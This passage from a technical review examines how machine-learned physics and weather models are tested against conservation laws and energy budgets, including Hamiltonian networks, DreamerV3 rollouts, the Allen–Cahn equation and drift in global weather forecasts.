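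The symplectic design did worse than both unconstrained networks on the two-body system, so it is still not reliably better. It also conserves only a learned energy, which need not match the physical energy. Running the model forward and then backward returns it to its start even if it has learned the wrong dynamics, so *LeHami* also compares backward rollouts with the true earlier frames. On two pendulums, the backward rollouts were about as accurate as forward rollouts for up to 20 steps.

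### Learning a conserved quantity

If nobody knows the energy formula, a network can try to learn a conserved quantity from trajectories. Bukowski and colleagues did this alongside their diffusion rollouts, using true positions and velocities instead of images. Their network f turns a state s into a single number, and its training loss is

$$\left\langle\big(f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\big)^2\right\rangle+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\ \varepsilon-\mathrm{Var}[f(s_0)]\big).$$

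The first term rewards an f that changes little from one step to the next. The second requires f to differ between trajectories, which prevents the trivial answer of one constant for every state. An optional third term uses energy labels. It rescales f and the true energy to the same mean and spread at the start of each trajectory, and penalises the difference between them.

| Squared correlation with true energy | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
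|---|---|---|---|
| With energy labels | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Without energy labels | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Bukowski and colleagues say the collapse happens because conservation alone is not enough to identify the energy. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so if E is constant, E² and sin E are too. A system can also have unrelated conserved quantities, such as v_x and x + v_xv_y/g for a projectile.

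This is true, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The projectile has the most alternatives to energy, yet it has the highest correlation. A swinging pendulum or a spring has one closed orbit for each energy, so every continuous conserved quantity is a function of energy alone. If that function rose steadily, it would usually correlate well with energy. A correlation near zero means either that the function both rises and falls, as the squared distance from the average energy does, or that f isn't really conserved.

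The loss makes the latter easy, because it compares states only 0.005 time units apart. The spring has a stiffness of 10, so its frequency is √10, and the mean squared change in its position over one step is about

$$(\sqrt{10}\times0.005)^2=0.00025$$

times the variance of the position. Position is not conserved at all, but it would get a very low loss. Measuring how much f varies over a whole trajectory would show which explanation is right.

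A function can also correlate with energy without being conserved. A simpler version of f, a weighted sum of polynomial and trigonometric terms, reached a squared correlation of 0.78 on the pendulum after a short training run with labels. It had learned mostly the squared angular velocity, which rises and falls with every swing. Longer training on more data raised the squared correlation to 0.9998. All these results come from single training runs.

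*Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (Saltzis and Tefas, 2026) combines prediction with the discovery of conserved quantities. Its network turns each state and its time into hidden variables. The paper proves that the network's prediction error on the training data is zero if and only if those variables stay constant along each trajectory segment. Simple polynomials in the hidden variables recovered the energy with an R² of at least 0.944 on three systems. But fitting those polynomials requires energy labels, and the method needs positions and momenta as input.

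### An energy-like quantity in DreamerV3

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, searched for a conserved quantity in DreamerV3, a widely used world model, after training it only on video of a frictionless pendulum. The search used no energy labels. It scored each candidate C, a polynomial in 12 combinations of the hidden variables, by

$$\frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within a trajectory}}{\text{total variance of } C}.$$

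This ratio is 0 for a conserved quantity. It is a stricter test than comparing neighbouring steps, because a quantity that changes slowly still varies over a long trajectory.

E and E² have equally good ratios, so Bao added a second criterion. It requires a single antisymmetric matrix B to turn the gradient of C into the model's motion, as in Hamilton's equations. The gradient of E² is 2E times that of E, so E² would need a different matrix at each energy. In practice the ratio mattered most, and the second criterion mainly made the results more consistent.

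In three trained models, the quantity the search found had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. But in six untrained models with random weights, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. A pendulum has essentially one conserved quantity, so a hidden state that retains the angle and velocity in any form will contain something like energy. Three models trained on a pendulum with friction gave correlations below 0.1, so the search does not find a conserved quantity in every model.

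The low ratio is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bao measured it while the model received a real frame at every step, and the energy in those frames was already nearly constant. When the model ran on its own predictions, the quantity drifted. Bao then nudged the hidden state back towards the starting value C₀ at each step:

$$z\leftarrow z-\alpha\,(C(z)-C_0)\,\frac{\nabla C}{\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2}.$$

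At the strongest setting, this correction reduced the pixel error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5%. Holding random polynomials constant in the same way usually increased the error, by a median of 54%. These results suggest that the drift causes a small part of the prediction error. However, in one of the three models, a random polynomial reduced the error by 21.9%, far more than the energy-like quantity did. Bao also fitted C on the same 52 trajectories he used to test the correction.

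### Friction and a simulated walker

*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether DreamerV3's rollouts respond to the forces that cause motion. The model controls a simulated two-legged walker and takes body measurements as input instead of images. The walker has motors and friction, so its energy is not conserved, and the paper tests dynamics more generally rather than energy conservation.

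The measure compares each predicted state with a constant-velocity forecast from the one before:

$$\mathrm{iKCE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\hat x_{t+1}-\mathrm{kin}(\hat x_t)\rVert^2.$$

Here x̂ is the height and vertical velocity of the body, and kin updates the height using that velocity. A model that only continued the current motion would score 0. Schäfer and colleagues varied the friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value, gave the model five observations at each setting, and had it predict the rest of a 64-step rollout.

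In the physics simulator, the measure fell as friction rose, with a slope of −0.22 on logarithmic scales (95% interval −0.30 to −0.14). In the model's rollouts, the slope was −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08), although the walker's real performance collapsed at low friction. The slope also stayed near zero in a model trained across the full range of friction, so missing training data at some friction levels does not explain the result.

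However, the rollouts do not look like constant-velocity motion. Their iKCE was about 30 times that of the physics simulator over 64 steps and 180 times over 16 steps. An error that large could also mask a real response to friction. In the simulator, low friction raised iKCE by about 0.00004, which is 1.5% of the model's average of 0.0026 and far too small to detect with 20 rollouts per setting. The model was also given only an eighth of a second of motion before predicting, less than one stride, which may be too little to infer the friction from.

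The timing of the errors is better evidence that the model misses part of the dynamics. In the simulator, the measure spikes sharply when a foot strikes the ground, and these spikes shift with the friction. In the model's rollouts, the measure shows a brief disturbance at the start and is smooth afterwards, with no spikes at footfalls.

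## Systems that lose energy or are driven from outside

Most systems people want to model exchange energy with their surroundings. Friction turns a pendulum's energy into heat, a motor adds energy, and a ball loses some at every bounce. A model of such a system is wrong if it conserves energy or retraces its path when time is reversed, so these models need different tests.

A model that describes only part of an isolated system has the same problem. Take two equal masses on springs, weakly joined so that they vibrate at frequency 1 when they move together and 1.1 when they move in opposition. If the first mass starts displaced and the second at rest, nearly all the energy moves to the second in about 31 time units, then returns. A correct model of the first mass alone should therefore lose energy and regain it. It also needs more than that mass's position and velocity as input, because these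 don't determine how much energy the second mass holds. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* that an atomic-scale model of an electrode at constant voltage, or of a system that gains and loses particles, may need extra state variables.

### An energy balance for a driven pendulum

When energy can enter and leave, the change in energy must equal the work put in minus the energy dissipated. For a pendulum of unit mass and length, with angle θ, angular velocity ω, friction coefficient γ and a driving torque τ(t), the motion and energy are

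$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\omega,\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=-g\sin\theta-\gamma\omega+\tau(t),\qquad E=\tfrac12\omega^2+g(1-\cos\theta).$$

Differentiating E and substituting the equations of motion cancels the gravity terms, which leaves

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\tau\omega-\gamma\omega^2,\qquad E(T)-E(0)=\int_0^T\tau\omega\,dt-\int_0^T\gamma\omega^2\,dt.$$

A researcher tests a model by computing both sides along the model's own rollout, using the true γ and τ. The left side minus the right side is the energy the model has created. This difference equals the work done by the model's force error, so this test also fails to detect an error that does no net work, such as slightly wrong gravity.

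The balance can reveal a model's error even when the model's energy is constant. Suppose g = 1, γ = 0.1, and a torque of 0.01 cos t drives small swings at their natural frequency. The swings settle at an amplitude of 0.1, where the torque supplies energy as fast as friction removes it, so the energy is constant. A model that has learned γ = 0.05 also settles at a constant energy, but its amplitude is 0.2 and its energy is four times too high. Along the model's path, true friction would remove twice as much energy as the torque supplies, so the balance is off by 31% of the total energy in every swing.

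If γ is unknown, the researcher can estimate it from how quickly the real pendulum loses energy with the torque switched off. Even without an estimate, the researcher can check the sign of the energy change, because the energy of an undriven pendulum must never rise. The damped-pendulum model that learned to gain energy because of its training solver would fail this test.

### Hamiltonian networks fitted to data with friction

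Greydanus and colleagues included a real pendulum in their 2019 experiments, using one recorded trajectory from an earlier study. They trained on the first four-fifths and tested on the rest.

| | Training loss | Test loss | Energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.0027 | 0.0022 | 0.390 |
| Hamiltonian network | 0.0092 | 0.0060 | 0.014 |

The real pendulum slowly lost energy, but the Hamiltonian network's rollout roughly conserved it. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. More training would not remove it, because friction shrinks the area of a patch of starting states over time, while a Hamiltonian network always preserves that area. Even on the training data, the Hamiltonian network's loss was more than three times the plain network's, a sign that it cannot represent the motion.

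The Hamiltonian network still had a much lower energy error than the plain network. The friction was slight and the test was short, so constant energy was nearly right. That would change in a long enough rollout, because the Hamiltonian network's pendulum would keep swinging after the real one had stopped. A low energy error over a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right law.

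A common remedy is to add a term for outside forces. Gruver and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}+g(q,p)\,u,$$

where the network learns g, and u is the control signal, or a constant if the only outside force is friction. They tested this on chain pendulums with drag. Hamiltonian networks without the extra term fitted the data poorly. Networks with it did well, but so did a neural ODE whose only built-in rule was that position changes through velocity, and it had a fraction of the parameters.

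The extra term also removes the guarantee about energy, because g can add energy to the pendulum. A safer form is a friction force −D**v**, where **v** = ∂H/∂p and the matrix D has no negative eigenvalues. The learned energy then changes at the rate −**v**·D**v**, which is never positive.

Gruver and colleagues then modeled simulated robots with motors and ground contact, such as a one-legged hopper. They trained the models on 40,000 trajectories of three states each and tested them on rollouts of 200 steps. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, apparently because they had trouble fitting even the training data. This is good evidence against using a Hamiltonian network by default, at least for systems where contact and control matter as much as they do for a walking robot.

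### A reversibility penalty on irreversible systems

The round-trip test fails for any system with friction, but a researcher can adapt it if the model has a separate friction term. Reversing time in x'' = −x − γv gives x'' = −x + γv, so the mass retraces its path if the researcher reverses the sign of γ as well as the velocity for the return leg.

Huh and colleagues applied their reversibility penalty to an oscillator with friction, x'' = −x − 0.1v, even though a perfect model of it would have a nonzero penalty. They tried two constant penalty weights, 0.5 and 1, and two that grew in proportion to time along the trajectory, ending at those values.

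| Mean squared error, multiplied by 100 | Plain network | Hamiltonian network | Plain network with reversal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 1.28 | 3.68 | 0.12 |
| Energy | 1.04 | 8.26 | 0.03 |

The network with a constant weight of 1 did not beat the other networks, and the one whose weight grew to 0.5 did especially well. Huh and colleagues explain that friction is proportional to velocity, so it fades as the motion dies away and the system becomes nearly reversible.

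This explanation is doubtful here. The training trajectories lasted only 3 time units, during which the amplitude fell by 14%, so friction weakened only slightly. The spring force weakens along with the friction, so their ratio stays the same.

A simpler explanation is that the plain network had learned too much friction. Huh and colleagues report that it lost energy too quickly, probably because the training data were few and noisy. The penalty discourages all friction, real or spurious, so a moderate weight can bring an overestimate closer to the truth, though a heavy weight would suppress the real friction too. If this is right, the penalty could make predictions worse when a network already underestimates friction, and the weight needs tuning on separate data.

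On a recording of two real coupled oscillators, the penalty also cut the plain network's error by 64% for one mass and 59% for the other. The Hamiltonian network's errors were 38 and 88 times the plain network's. The recording is a single trajectory, but the increase in error from strict conservation is too large to be an accident of training.

### Free energy that can only fall

Some systems only relax toward equilibrium. For example, when two metals separate in a hot alloy, they form regions that slowly merge and smooth out. At a fixed temperature, the free energy, which is the energy minus temperature times entropy, falls during this process. A learned model of such a system can be tested on whether its free energy falls steadily instead of whether its energy is conserved.

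Hu, Ji and Li (2026), in *Data-Driven Free-Energy Learning from Trajectories via Structure-Preserving Exponential Time Differencing*, studied the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard model of such processes. A field u(x, t) is near −1 in one phase and near 1 in the other. Its free energy and motion are

$$\mathcal E=\int\left(\tfrac12\varepsilon^2|\nabla u|^2+F(u)\right)dx,\qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\varepsilon^2\nabla^2u-F'(u).$$

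The first term penalises boundaries between phases, and F has a minimum at each phase. Differentiating and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{dt}=-\int\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}\right)^2dx\le 0.$$

Hu and colleagues trained a network to output F, using 1,200 pairs of neighbouring snapshots and no energy labels. They supplied the diffusion term and used an integrator that provably lowers the learned free energy at any step size, if one of its settings exceeds the largest curvature of F. The training data ended at t = 1.2. In a run to t = 50, the final error was 0.77%, compared with 0.27% for the same integrator with the exact F.

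In a separate run to t = 4, with the free energy checked at every step, the largest increase was 5 × 10⁻⁷, below the tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for single-precision rounding.

That check uses the learned free energy, which Hu and colleagues point out would fall even if the network had learned the wrong F. A model whose state never changes would also pass, since its free energy never rises. A stricter test uses the full equation and compares the fall in the true free energy with the integral of (∂u/∂t)² along the rollout. This would detect free energy that falls at the wrong rate, as well as free energy that rises.

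The long run is impressive, but the task is fairly easy because the network has to learn one function of one variable, and relaxation tends to shrink many errors. An unconstrained network of about the same size, which had to learn the whole update, had an average error of 42% at t = 4, and one of its 12 runs failed.

The comparison is weaker evidence of the value of learning an energy. A third network learned the force −F′(u) directly and had an error of 0.36%, compared with 0.15% for the network that learned F. But any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another, so the force learned by the third network also has a corresponding free energy. The difference in error must come from something else, such as how smoothly each network fits the data.

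### Mass and energy budgets in weather models

The atmosphere takes in sunlight, radiates heat to space, and exchanges heat and water with the ground and oceans. Its mass of dry air is effectively constant over a forecast. Its water should change by evaporation minus precipitation, and its energy by

$$E(T)-E(0)=\int_0^T\left(\Phi_{\rm top}-\Phi_{\rm surface}\right)dt,$$

where Φ is the net downward flow of energy through the top or bottom of the atmosphere.

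Most learned weather models don't output all these flows, so researchers often measure drift in global totals instead. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) measured it in ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. They fitted a line to each total and, for water and energy, subtracted the trend in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most of these models train. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are neural networks, NeuralGCM combines a network with a conventional solver, and HRES is the European weather centre's conventional forecast. The last column converts the energy drift to watts per square metre, assuming the atmosphere holds about 2.6 billion joules per square metre.

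| Model | Dry air (% per day) | Water (% per day) | Energy (% per day) | Energy (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.0101 | −3 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.0175 | −5 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.0023 | −0.7 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.0029 | +0.9 |

The percentages for energy look small because the total includes all the heat in the air, most of which never changes. Pangu-Weather's drift of 5 watts per square meter is about 2% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would be a large error in a climate simulation.

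Kasteleyn and colleagues conclude that purely data-driven models conserve mass and energy poorly. The reported figures support this for dry air and water, but GraphCast's energy drift is less than a quarter of the conventional forecast's. NeuralGCM's result for dry air is weak evidence, because the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5 instead of the model's own.

Some other learned models do better, and some do worse. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) reports that average surface pressure, which measures the total weight of the air, changed by at most 0.009% over ten days. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes a much more detailed model, STRATA. In one 24-hour run, STRATA gained 0.51% in dry air, 4.8% in water vapour and 0.76% in energy. A physics-based simulation of the same period gained 0.30% in vapour and had almost no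 drift in dry air or energy. Most of STRATA's energy gain probably came with the extra air and vapour.

A model can also have a serious fault that barely changes its global energy total. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that most models trained on squared error lose 5 to 15% of their kinetic energy over 15 days, because they blur small-scale winds. Kinetic energy is only about 0.05% of the atmosphere's total energy, so this loss would hardly show in the energy budget. It also hardly shows in the forecast error, which depends mostly on large-scale patterns.

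Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, went further and enforced the budgets. They trained two versions of a model called FuXi to predict the flows as well as the weather. After every six-hour step, one version made these corrections:

1. Scale the moisture so that the mass of dry air equals its starting value.
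2. Scale the precipitation so that the water budget balances.
3. Scale the temperature so that the energy budget balances.

The error in the energy budget fell from around 10¹⁶ watts, or 20 watts per square metre, to around 10⁹ watts. The error in dry air fell by 80 to 95%. These figures show that the corrections work as designed, but not that the model has learned the physics. The flows in the budget are the model's own predictions, so the budget could balance perfectly even if the model had the wrong amount of sunlight.

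Better forecasts are stronger evidence that the corrections help. The uncorrected version predicted drizzle in places that should be dry, and its rain forecasts for the first two days were about 20% worse than the European centre's. The corrected version's rain forecasts were only slightly worse than the centre's for the first three days and 5 to 7% better after that. Temperature, pressure and wind forecasts also improved, mostly after day four. The corrections did not reduce the blurring.

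ERA5 does not balance its budgets, which limits what any model can learn from it. The uncorrected FuXi's budget errors were about as large as those in ERA5, its training data. But the changes in ERA5's total energy average out to about zero, while FuXi's tended to be gains. As with the spring that had slight negative friction, the harm comes from errors that keep the same sign.

Ten days may also be too short to reveal a drift. In *WIND* (2026), the mass of dry air in a learned model fluctuated much as it does in ERA5 for about 200 days, then drifted. Steering each step towards the correct mass kept it steady for a four-year run without retraining the model.
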